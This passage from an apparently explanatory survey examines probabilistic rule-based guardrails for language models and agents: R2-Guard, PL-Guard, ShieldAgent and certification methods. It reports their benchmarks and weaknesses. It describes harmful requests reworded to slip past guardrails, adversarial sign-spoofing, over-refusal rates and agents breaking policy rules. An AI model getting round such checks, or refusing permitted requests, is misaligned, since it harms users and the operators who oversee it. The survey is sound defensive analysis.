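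In Kang and Li's example text, a woman wakes up in bed with a stranger after drinking and wants to hurt herself. The detectors give probabilities of 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for intent to self-harm, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for unsafe, so a cut-off of 0.5 would let the text through. The rules raise the probability of unsafe to 0.63. A world where the text concerns self-harm but is safe breaks a direct rule, so that world becomes less likely and the probability of unsafe rises. If SelfHarm ⇒ Unsafe were the only rule, with a weight of 5, the probability of unsafe would rise from 0.48 to 0.58.

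Scoring every world would be slow, because 35 categories and the overall verdict, Unsafe, allow 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion of them. To reduce this number, R2-Guard can divide the categories into clusters and reason about one cluster at a time, including Unsafe in each. Five clusters of seven categories, for instance, would have 5 × 2⁸ = 1,280 worlds in total. Clustering leaves out any rule that connects two clusters, but in Kang and Li's test it cut the reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text without lowering accuracy.

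The detectors took much longer than the reasoning. LlamaGuard alone took 1.34 seconds per text, and the whole system took 1.35. These times are hard to reconcile with the 63% of running time that Wan and colleagues attributed to R2-Guard's reasoning, so reasoning's share probably depends heavily on the hardware and the detectors.

### Where the improvement comes from

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. The version without rules uses the highest score given by any of the same detectors. Aegis is one of those detectors, and the table shows its better-scoring version. Kang and Li built the TwinSafety test set from pairs of texts with similar wording, one safe and one unsafe.

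| System | Average of six test sets | Average without TwinSafety | TwinSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis alone | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.773 |
| All detectors, no rules | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.642 |
| With direct rules | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.661 |
| With all 52 rules | 0.882 | 0.902 | 0.780 |

Most of the improvement comes from the 17 rules between categories, which add 0.041 to the average on top of the 0.008 from direct rules. Without the direct rules, nothing connects these 17 rules to Unsafe, and the average falls to 0.436.

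Rules between categories adjust each detector's score in light of the others. Suppose severe toxicity scores 0.6 but toxicity only 0.1. Anything severely toxic is also toxic, so these scores conflict. If SevereToxicity ⇒ Toxicity is a hard rule, the probability of severe toxicity falls to 0.13. If toxicity scores 0.9 instead, it falls only to 0.57. The rule discounts isolated false alarms, but it would also discount a correct alarm if the other score was wrong.

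Nearly half of the total gain comes from TwinSafety, where taking the highest score did much worse than using Aegis alone, and the full set of rules did only slightly better than Aegis. The rules there mainly corrected errors caused by a crude way of combining detectors. A simple classifier trained on the same 35 scores might have corrected them too, but Kang and Li's baselines don't include one. On the other five test sets, the gain is a useful but modest 0.031.

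### Weights learned from invented scores

R2-Guard can learn its weights without labelled texts. The software draws random category scores and rejects sets that clearly contradict a rule, such as a high score for self-harm instructions with a low one for self-harm. It labels each remaining set unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5, then adjusts the weights until the system's classifications match these labels. The method takes few resources, but the labels contain no information about real messages or how much harm they do.

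The exact weights mattered little as long as they were large enough. On one test set, R2-Guard scored 0.927 with learned weights, 0.931 with every rule's weight fixed at 10, and 0.928 with every weight fixed at 1,000. Small weights did worse, with a score of 0.897 at a weight of 3. A weight of 1,000 makes a rule effectively a hard constraint, so R2-Guard performs about as well with hard rules and uncertain category scores as it does with learned soft rules.

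However, large weights can inflate the final probability. If the detectors gave a harmless text 0.1 for Unsafe and for each of the 35 categories, the direct rules alone, at a weight of 5, would raise the probability that the text is unsafe to 0.81. Several categories also measure the same thing, since three of the four detectors have their own score for self-harm. The area under the precision–recall curve wouldn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how a system ranks texts, but a platform that blocks everything above 0.5 would block harmless texts like this one.

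The robustness results have the same problem. Kang and Li tested harmful requests that attackers had altered to get past a guardrail, and counted how many scored above 0.5. In the main set of attacks, R2-Guard caught almost 99%, compared with 75% for the same detectors without rules. Against two methods that reword the whole request, it caught only about 58% and 37%, although some of the reworded requests were less harmful than the originals. Every request in this test was harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. R2-Guard's advantage over the other systems may be real, but the test doesn't measure how many false alarms would come with it.

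### PL-Guard: acting on the strongest rule

PL-Guard's ProbLog rules are strict and have no weights; only the predicates have probabilities. After a language model has drafted an answer, the system asks a language model whether each predicate is true, for example whether the request seeks help with fraud or whether the answer gives practical steps. It takes the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. *PL-Guard* acknowledges that these probabilities are uncalibrated.

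The main version of PL-Guard has 16 predicates, eight rules that define unsafe answers and five that define unnecessary refusals. ProbLog could combine the eight unsafe rules into one probability, but then low probabilities would add up, as they did in the robot's alarm example, and a more detailed policy would raise more alarms just because it has more rules. PL-Guard therefore acts on the strongest rule. If any unsafe rule exceeds 0.5, it recommends refusing or rewriting the answer. If none does but a refusal rule exceeds 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft. The unsafe rules take priority because a harmful answer usually does more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

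When only the strongest rule counts, three separate dangers with a probability of 0.45 each trigger nothing, even though there would be an 83% chance that at least one was real if they were independent. Rules with two conditions are also hard to trigger. If the request is harmful with probability 0.7 and the answer gives harmful details with probability 0.7, ProbLog multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.49, just below the threshold.

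For the test prompt "How do I blow up a balloon?", the draft answer was a refusal. PL-Guard assigned a probability of 0.867 that the answer was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.54 that the refusal was unnecessary, and the final answer was helpful. If the probability of a harmless context had been 0.57, the system would have kept the refusal.

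The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. Phi-3-medium, a language model from 2024, wrote the answers and scored the predicates. It also acted as the judge in a rival system, reviewing its own drafts against the written policy. A model from the Qwen family graded the final answers.

| System | Unsafe answers to unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests | Seconds per request |
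|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

Compared with the model judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers and refused 23 more safe requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are unsafe, then at these rates PL-Guard would prevent five or six more unsafe answers and refuse about 9,200 more safe requests. The actual number of unnecessary refusals would be lower because most ordinary requests don't sound dangerous, although a medical or legal helpline receives many that do.

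More detailed policies helped only up to a point. Unsafe answers fell from 2.0% with four predicates to 0.5% with 16, and refusals of safe requests fell from 16.4% to 14.4%. Using 24 predicates changed neither rate and added two seconds per request. The number of unsafe answers fell only from four to one, so chance could explain the drop. More detail might also help on a harder benchmark.

In one case counted as a failure, a user asked how to get another person's official record. PL-Guard estimated a probability of only 0.06 that the request was harmful and 0.11 that the answer was, so the unsafe rule had a probability of 0.006 and the system kept the answer, which named the right government office. The ProbLog program calculated correctly from these inputs, but no predicate covered other people's records or whether the user had permission to see them. The failure label is debatable, since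 sending someone to an official channel is arguably safe. The cause was easy to find because the decision record includes every probability.

PL-Guard sends its recommendation to Phi-3-medium rather than blocking anything itself. Phi-3-medium writes the final answer and may not follow the recommendation. As with the driving safeguard GuardAD, asking the model again is less intrusive than overriding it but doesn't guarantee a safe result.

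### ShieldAgent: company policies for web agents

Language-model agents can delete files, buy things and post messages, so their guardrails must check actions as well as text. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) takes the rules for these checks from documents such as the EU AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab.

GPT-4o first copies out each policy with its definitions, scope and source reference, then translates the policies into temporal logic. For example, one GitLab policy becomes the rule that the agent must not delete confidential data if the user isn't authorised. The software then alternates between merging duplicate rules and rewriting vague ones so that a tool can check their conditions. Human review of the result is optional. Finally, the software groups the rules by action, so that a proposed deletion triggers only the rules relevant to deletion.

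When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the relevant rules and plans how to check their conditions. It can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a moderation service. Each predicate ends up simply true or false, so the rule layer receives no information about how uncertain a check was. Generated code then tests every rule, and an MLN compares the world where the agent acts with the world where it doesn't. ShieldAgent allows the action if

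P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where the user chooses ε. Suppose a deletion breaks one rule with weight 1 and no other rule distinguishes the two worlds. Then P(act) is 0.27 and P(do not act) is 0.73, a difference of −0.46. With ε = 0, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion, and it would do so for any positive weight, however small. With ε = −0.5, it allows the deletion. The weights therefore affect the decision only if the user tolerates some violations or if other rules favour the action.

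Chen and colleagues use soft rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. A weight here partly measures trust in the rule, which is different from both the frequency of compliance and the seriousness of a breach. The software learns the weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe, with the loss

max(0, −y × [P(act) − P(do not act)])

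where y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. If every rule forbids something and has a positive weight, acting is never the more probable option, so unsafe examples add nothing to the loss. Safe actions that appear to break a rule do add to it, and each one lowers that rule's weight. A correct rule can thus lose weight because a tool misread the situation, and catching real violations will not restore it.

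ShieldAgent's own benchmark has 3,110 recorded action sequences from six web environments. Half of the sequences are safe, and the other half come from attacks on the agent or on the websites it visits. The table averages results across the two kinds of attack. *Rule recall* is the share of broken rules that a system correctly identifies.

| System | Accuracy | False alarms | Rule recall | Seconds per sample |
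|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent's gain over the best competing method is about eight percentage points. The 11.3% in the paper's abstract matches its relative gain over GPT-4o when GPT-4o checks one rule at a time. If the accuracy figure weights safe and unsafe sequences equally, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. Its rule recall is the more impressive result, because a person reviewing a blocked action needs to know which rule the action broke.

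ShieldAgent also did best on three existing benchmarks, with accuracy between 87% and 94%. According to the caption for one of them, AgentHarm, the reported numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1. Altering experimental results this way is odd, though the change is too small to affect the ranking.

In a live test, ShieldAgent gave a web agent feedback on each step. The share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%, the largest improvement in the six environments.

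None of these tests compares ShieldAgent with and without its weights, so the gains could come from better rules, the checking tools or the fine-tuned models that operate some of those tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes the more basic objection that ShieldAgent cannot guarantee compliance, even though its last step is formal, because it relies on language models to find and carry out its checks. Other guardrails enforce unweighted rules in ordinary software.

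### Context, irony and new harms

R2-Guard's rules show how hard it is to express moderation in general statements. Under one rule, profanity implies harassment, which a direct rule classifies as unsafe, although people can swear without harassing anyone. Under another, text about self-harm isn't sexual, yet Kang and Li's main example contains both kinds of content. Weights soften these rules but can't distinguish swearing at somebody from swearing in front of them.

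That distinction depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what tone. Tomkins and colleagues modelled some of this context through friendship. R2-Guard scores each text separately, and PL-Guard evaluates only one request and its answer, so neither receives any information about whether two people are joking. PL-Guard has a predicate for figurative language, but a language model has to recognise the irony before the rule can apply. R2-Guard's lowest score across the six test sets was on TwinSafety, which includes proverbs and double meanings.

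Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that weighted rules and probabilistic circuits also lack the structure that real policies need. For example, a customer-service policy might require a human to take over after someone has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Checking this requires comparing messages and counting. Mazza and Levi have a language model write Python code that queries small models with narrow questions and combines the answers. On the customer-service task, the code was right 82% of the time, compared with 58% for a method that learns weighted rules from examples. On a second task, checking an agent's research plan, the scores were 87% and 73%.

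Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a company in this business, and designed both the system and the benchmark. Unlike the systems above, the weighted-rule method they tested learns its rules from samples and combines them with logistic regression. ProbLog programs can count and define relations step by step, so the objection applies more to flat lists of weighted conditions, such as R2-Guard's, than to probabilistic rule languages in general.

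Some policies can't be enforced perfectly, whatever language the rules are written in. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files doesn't, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would do so. A guard could block all doubtful programs, but the paper points out that withholding permitted information can also be dangerous, for example when it would have helped someone recognise a threat.

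A more common problem is new harms. A rule layer can't respond to a new kind of fraud, for example, until somebody adds a predicate for it. Kang and Li think this is unlikely to matter much because laws and company policies already list the categories of unsafe content, but people often write those policies after the harm has appeared. Kang and Li also suggest sending texts unlike any known category to a human reviewer, but they haven't tested this.

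### Changing the policy without retraining

The best reply to these objections is that people can edit a rule layer quickly. When PL-Guard missed the request for someone's record, the fix was to add predicates for third-party records and permission, along with rules that use them. Kang and Li tested this kind of change by adding the categories of hate, sexual content, harassment and violence to R2-Guard one at a time. R2-Guard handled each new category well without any retraining of the rule layer.

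The work an edit saves depends on the detectors. In PL-Guard, a new predicate is a sentence that a language model reads, so adding one takes minutes. But someone has to check that the model interprets it correctly. R2-Guard needs a separate detector for each new category, and someone has to train one if none exists.

Models that read a policy as text, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, don't need retraining either, but changing a rule has a more predictable effect than changing the text. An editor can work out which verdicts a new ProbLog clause could alter, whereas a new sentence in a prompt may change how a model treats unrelated cases.

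### Old models and no documented deployment

Most of these comparisons use language models that are now old. GPT-4o was the strongest prompted baseline for R2-Guard and the main baseline for ShieldAgent, while PL-Guard used Phi-3-medium throughout. All three results are consistent with rules helping weaker models that struggle to apply a long policy in one step.

Mazza and Levi's results suggest that this advantage shrinks as models improve. GPT-5.5, which is no longer the strongest model available, scored 89% on both the customer-service and research-plan tasks when given the policy as text and time to reason. The Python programs scored 82% and 87% with a small model. But GPT-5.5 was less consistent on another task, where its answer changed at least once in five runs for 37% of the samples, compared with 5% to 7% for two open-weight models running the programs. A platform that has to explain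 to users why it removed their posts might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for more consistent verdicts.

The papers on R2-Guard, PL-Guard, ShieldAgent and the cyberbullying model document no use by a platform. Kang and Li, and Chen and colleagues, list eBay and Virtue AI among their funders, but don't say that either company uses the systems. The cyberbullying study used tweets that people had already posted. Without live traffic, none of these studies could measure how users adapt to a rule, how many appeal a decision, or how often moderators have to change the policy.

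## Testing a rule layer before relying on it

Even without records of live use, designers can learn a great deal about a rule layer by staging failures and tracing each one to its cause.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose the delivery robot drives at a person in a staged trial. The system may lack a predicate or a rule, a detector may have been wrong, a weight may be too small, or the motion controller may have failed to act on a correct output from the rule layer. The designers can tell these faults apart by correcting one part of the system at a time, starting with the motion controller and working back to the detectors.

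| Fault | Test that exposes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored verdict | Force the verdict to "do not move" | The robot keeps rolling |
| Wrong detection | Enter the true predicate values by hand | PersonNear was 0.1 with a nurse in the corridor |
| Wrong weight | Make the safety rule hard | Three urgent packages outweighed one person |
| Missing rule | Ask experts to write a rule for the scene with the existing predicates | The robot detects oxygen tubing and drives over it |
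| Missing predicate | Look for a safe scene with the same predicate values | Nothing in the vocabulary describes a trailing cable |

The test for a missing predicate works because no rule can distinguish two scenes that have the same predicate values. The hand-written rules for World2Rules served as a similar check.

One failure can have two causes. If the camera misses the nurse while the robot carries three urgent packages, entering the nurse's presence by hand doesn't correct the verdict, because P(Move) is 0.73 even with the right input. Making the safety rule a hard constraint doesn't correct it either while the camera still reports an empty corridor. The designers should keep each correction in place while they test the next, then restore the original parts one at a time.

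If the inputs, rules and weights are correct but the verdict is still wrong, the remaining possible cause is an arithmetic error, such as the rounding to zero that Leslin and colleagues guard against. In small tests, comparing the result with a sum over all possible worlds will reveal such an error.

A record of every probability, like the one *PL-Guard* keeps, speeds up the search but won't reveal a reasoning shortcut.

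### Whether the weights earn their place

A system can pass all these tests even if its weights don't improve its performance. To check whether they do, the designers should compare the system with three alternatives on the same scenes.

One baseline uses the detectors without the rules, so the robot stops whenever PersonNear exceeds a cut-off. With many detectors, a simple classifier trained on their outputs is a fairer comparison than the highest single score. If the baseline does as well as the full system, the rules aren't preventing additional breaches, though they may still be worth having for their explanations.

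Another baseline uses the same rules but makes them all hard. Published results differ on whether weights improve on this. R2-Guard scored about the same with learned weights as with every weight set to 1,000, which makes the rules effectively hard, whereas Kirchheim and Ortmeier's rules about faces worked far better with weights than as strict rules.

The last baseline is a current language model with the policy in its prompt. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues gave the same airline policy to two OpenAI models, neither of which is still current. GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of runs, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. A rule layer that looked valuable compared with GPT-4o would therefore look much less valuable compared with GPT-5.

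Each system needs its own cut-off, chosen on separate data so that all of them stop needlessly about equally often. Otherwise one can look safer just because it stops more. Every system faces the same scenes, so the comparison depends on the scenes where they disagree. Suppose the weighted rules get eight scenes right that the hard rules get wrong, and the reverse happens in two. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 11% of the time, so ten disagreements are too few to establish which is better.

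### Counting breaches and needless stops

A robot that never moves never breaks PersonNear ⇒ not Move, so a breach rate means little without the rate of needless stops. Both figures need intervals. If a system has no breaches in n independent trials, the highest breach rate p that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a rule layer completes 20 trials without a breach, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 14%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a breach, or about 4,700 if there is one breach. GuardAD had eight collisions in 20 trials, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64% for its collision rate.

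A fleet of 24 robots that each pass 50 people a day would reach three thousand encounters in under three days. But at 1,200 encounters a day, a breach rate of 0.1% would mean more than one breach daily, so a hospital may need a much lower limit and a much longer trial.

Ordinary encounters also provide little evidence about rare hazards. If oxygen tubing crosses the robot's path once in 1,000 encounters, 3,000 encounters will include about three such cases. Even if the robot breaches no rule in those three, the upper 95% confidence limit on its breach rate in such cases is 63%. The designers have to stage the rare cases and count them separately.

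The trials must be independent, so 3,000 frames of one corridor don't count as 3,000 trials. If the designers change a weight after a failure, the count starts again. Testers can't take the count from the rule layer's own log, because it omits every person the detectors miss.

Suppose the robot commits no breaches in 3,000 encounters and makes 40 needless stops on 1,000 trips through empty corridors. The designers should publish both a breach rate below about 0.1% and a needless-stop rate between about 3% and 5.4%. A ward manager can then judge whether the deliveries will arrive on time.

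### Proving that small changes cannot alter a verdict

Trials cover only a sample of the situations a robot will meet. Formal certification proves that a verdict stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers developed it mainly to defend against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool a network, but the proof also covers sensor noise within that distance.

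The first step is to bound how far each detector's output can move. A common technique, randomized smoothing, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and averages the detector's answers. If the average is p, a change of total size C leaves it between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. If PersonNear averages 0.9 and C is half of σ, PersonNear stays between 0.78 and 0.96.

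The designers next use the rules to compute P(Move) across this range. In the Markov logic network with weights 2 and 1 and an urgent delivery, P(Move) lies between 0.31 and 0.47, so no change of that size can make moving more probable than staying. If C equals σ, however, PersonNear can fall to 0.61 and P(Move) can rise to 0.56, so the designers can't certify the verdict.

With one uncertain predicate, checking both ends of the range is enough. For the general problem, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proved a hardness result in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. Deciding whether bounded changes in the detectors can shift a Markov logic network's answer by more than a set amount is at least as hard as estimating the answer itself, which makes it #P-hard. The proof adds an adjustable weight to every world where the answer is yes. The output is most sensitive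 to this weight when yes and no are equally probable, so anyone who could measure the sensitivity could find the weight where that happens and calculate the original probability from it.

The certification method assumes that exact inference is available. The network's answer is the total score of the worlds where a statement is true divided by the total score of all worlds. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives a safe upper bound. This bound is loose because the two extremes may require different detector outputs. To tighten it, the method adds terms that cancel when the numerator and denominator use the same outputs, then searches for the terms that give the tightest bound.

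Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested a rule layer on 25 detectors for 18 primate species and seven larger groups, with rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape". With noise of σ = 0.25 and image changes of up to 0.5, an attack on a fifth of the detectors left 60% of answers provably correct with the rules, compared with 20% without them. When half of the detectors were attacked, the figures were 34% and 20%. The figure without rules hardly changes with the number of detectors attacked, which suggests that it describes an attacked detector on its own. If so, much of the advantage comes from evidence that the rules carry over from the detectors that were not attacked.

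The rules also made some wrong answers stable. With changes of up to 0.25 and a fifth of the detectors under attack, 90% of answers were provably stable, but only 76% were provably stable and correct. About one answer in seven was therefore wrong and would stay wrong under any change within those limits. The detector without rules had no such answers.

### Larger rule layers and newer methods

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, replaced exact inference with a graph neural network trained to imitate a Markov logic network. The network's running time grows in proportion to the number of rules, so they could use 163 predicates and 1,590 rules to classify photographs of 50 animal species. They then applied randomized smoothing to the whole system. With image changes of up to 2.0, 61.8% of test images had a provably correct label, compared with 36.0% for the best rival. On traffic signs,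 with changes of up to 0.4, the gain was only from 83.3% to 84.4%.

This certificate covers the label that the trained system gives, not whether the graph network still follows the rules it learned to imitate. A change of 2.0 is also small, far less than a nurse in a dark coat would cause. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, it alters each value by about 1.3 of the usual 256 brightness levels.

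*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a set of possible labels. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses a separate batch of labelled examples to construct sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those examples, and an attack breaks that assumption. COLEP restores the guarantee by calculating how far an attack could move each score and enlarging the sets to match. It uses probabilistic circuits for exact inference over 28 rules for traffic signs, 30 for everyday objects and 187 for animals.

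Every rule has a weight of 1.5, which is weaker than it sounds. In one of their examples, an attack makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign with probability 0.9, while the shape detector correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. The rule that stop signs are octagons lowers the 0.9 to

0.9 / (0.1 × e^1.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.67

The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to bring it below one half. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so a system could meet it and still miss every example of a rare hazard.

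More recent work certifies the networks and the rules together. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, attach a compiled circuit to the networks that feed it and compute lower and upper bounds at every step. This is fast but gives wide ranges. For example, if p is between 0.7 and 0.9 and m is between 0.4 and 0.6, the true result of the robot's circuit, (1 − p) + p × (1 − m), lies between 0.46 and 0.72. Step-by-step bounds give 0.38 to 0.84, because they let p be high in one part of the formula and low in the other. The wider range always contains the true one, so any verdict certified with it is sound.

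In tests on adding handwritten digits, the fast method certified slightly fewer cases than exact calculation through the circuit. For sums of five digits, the fast method certified 76.7% of cases and the exact calculation certified 78.3%. With larger image changes, the exact calculation didn't finish any five-digit case in 72 hours.

Manginas and colleagues also tested two driving networks, one that detects red lights and stopped cars and one that chooses whether to brake. The rules require braking for either hazard. When each pixel value could change by 0.00001, the method certified 96.8% of test images. At 0.0001 it certified 82.6%, and at 0.001 it certified none, although 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness level if values run from 0 to 1. A failed proof doesn't mean the car would break the rule, but as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis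 for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, formal methods give no useful information about changes beyond the certified bounds. The certified property also doesn't guarantee safe driving, because both networks could miss a red light and still agree with each other.

| Work | What the certificate covers | Largest rule layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhao and colleagues | The answer of a Markov logic network with exact inference | 25 detectors |
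| Zhang, Li and colleagues | The label from the whole trained system | 163 predicates, 1,590 rules |
| Kang, Gürel and colleagues | How often a set of labels includes the true one | 187 rules in four circuits |
| Manginas and colleagues | The output of the networks and compiled rules together | Sums of six digits, or four driving predicates |

For a hospital robot, these certificates are a useful check against sensor noise and tampering. They can't replace the staged trials, because none of their bounds cover a person half hidden behind a trolley.

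### When plain checks are enough

Many rules for software agents don't need a detector. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents that use tools, such as an assistant that can cancel airline tickets. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety policy, and 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven included rules precise enough to check. A good score on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a rule layer enforces a company's policy.

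The researchers then examined three policies, for airline bookings, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. The medical benchmark had no suitable policy, so language models wrote one. Ordinary software could guarantee 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant requirements without weights. The share was 94% for the car assistant and 60% for medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. These are the researchers' own judgments, and they did not build ten of the medical checks because they lacked the medical knowledge.

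The table shows what happened when they added the checks. The policy was in the prompt throughout.

| Task and model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

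The checks didn't make the agents less useful. The gains for the car assistant and medical records were too large to be chance, but those for airline bookings could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong one. They inferred a violation rate of 0% with the checks in place because the software rejects every call that fails a check. They didn't measure the rate, so it wouldn't reflect violations caused by a bug in a check.

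*LEANGUARD* (2026) replaces ordinary code with policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It provably allows a tool call only if the policy permits it. Such guarantees are limited; in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), "certified" means only that enforcement is correct relative to fixed predicates, or that average risk stays within a bound under stated statistical assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that if a learned model does the final check instead, even a strong one accepts too many bad cases to keep violations below 1%.

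Weights would not improve the ticket check, because the airline's database records whether the ticket belongs to the customer. With a finite weight, enough small benefits could justify cancelling another person's flight.

The 33 requirements that plain checks couldn't guarantee concern matters such as tone, invented facts and what counts as an explicit request. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing it with a weaker but more precise rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is enforceable, but it would refuse customers who ask in other words. A detector could instead estimate the probability that the customer has asked, and a probabilistic rule could act on the estimate. This would probably cause fewer needless refusals, but the airline would lose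 the guarantee and would have to measure both needless refusals and unrequested offers.
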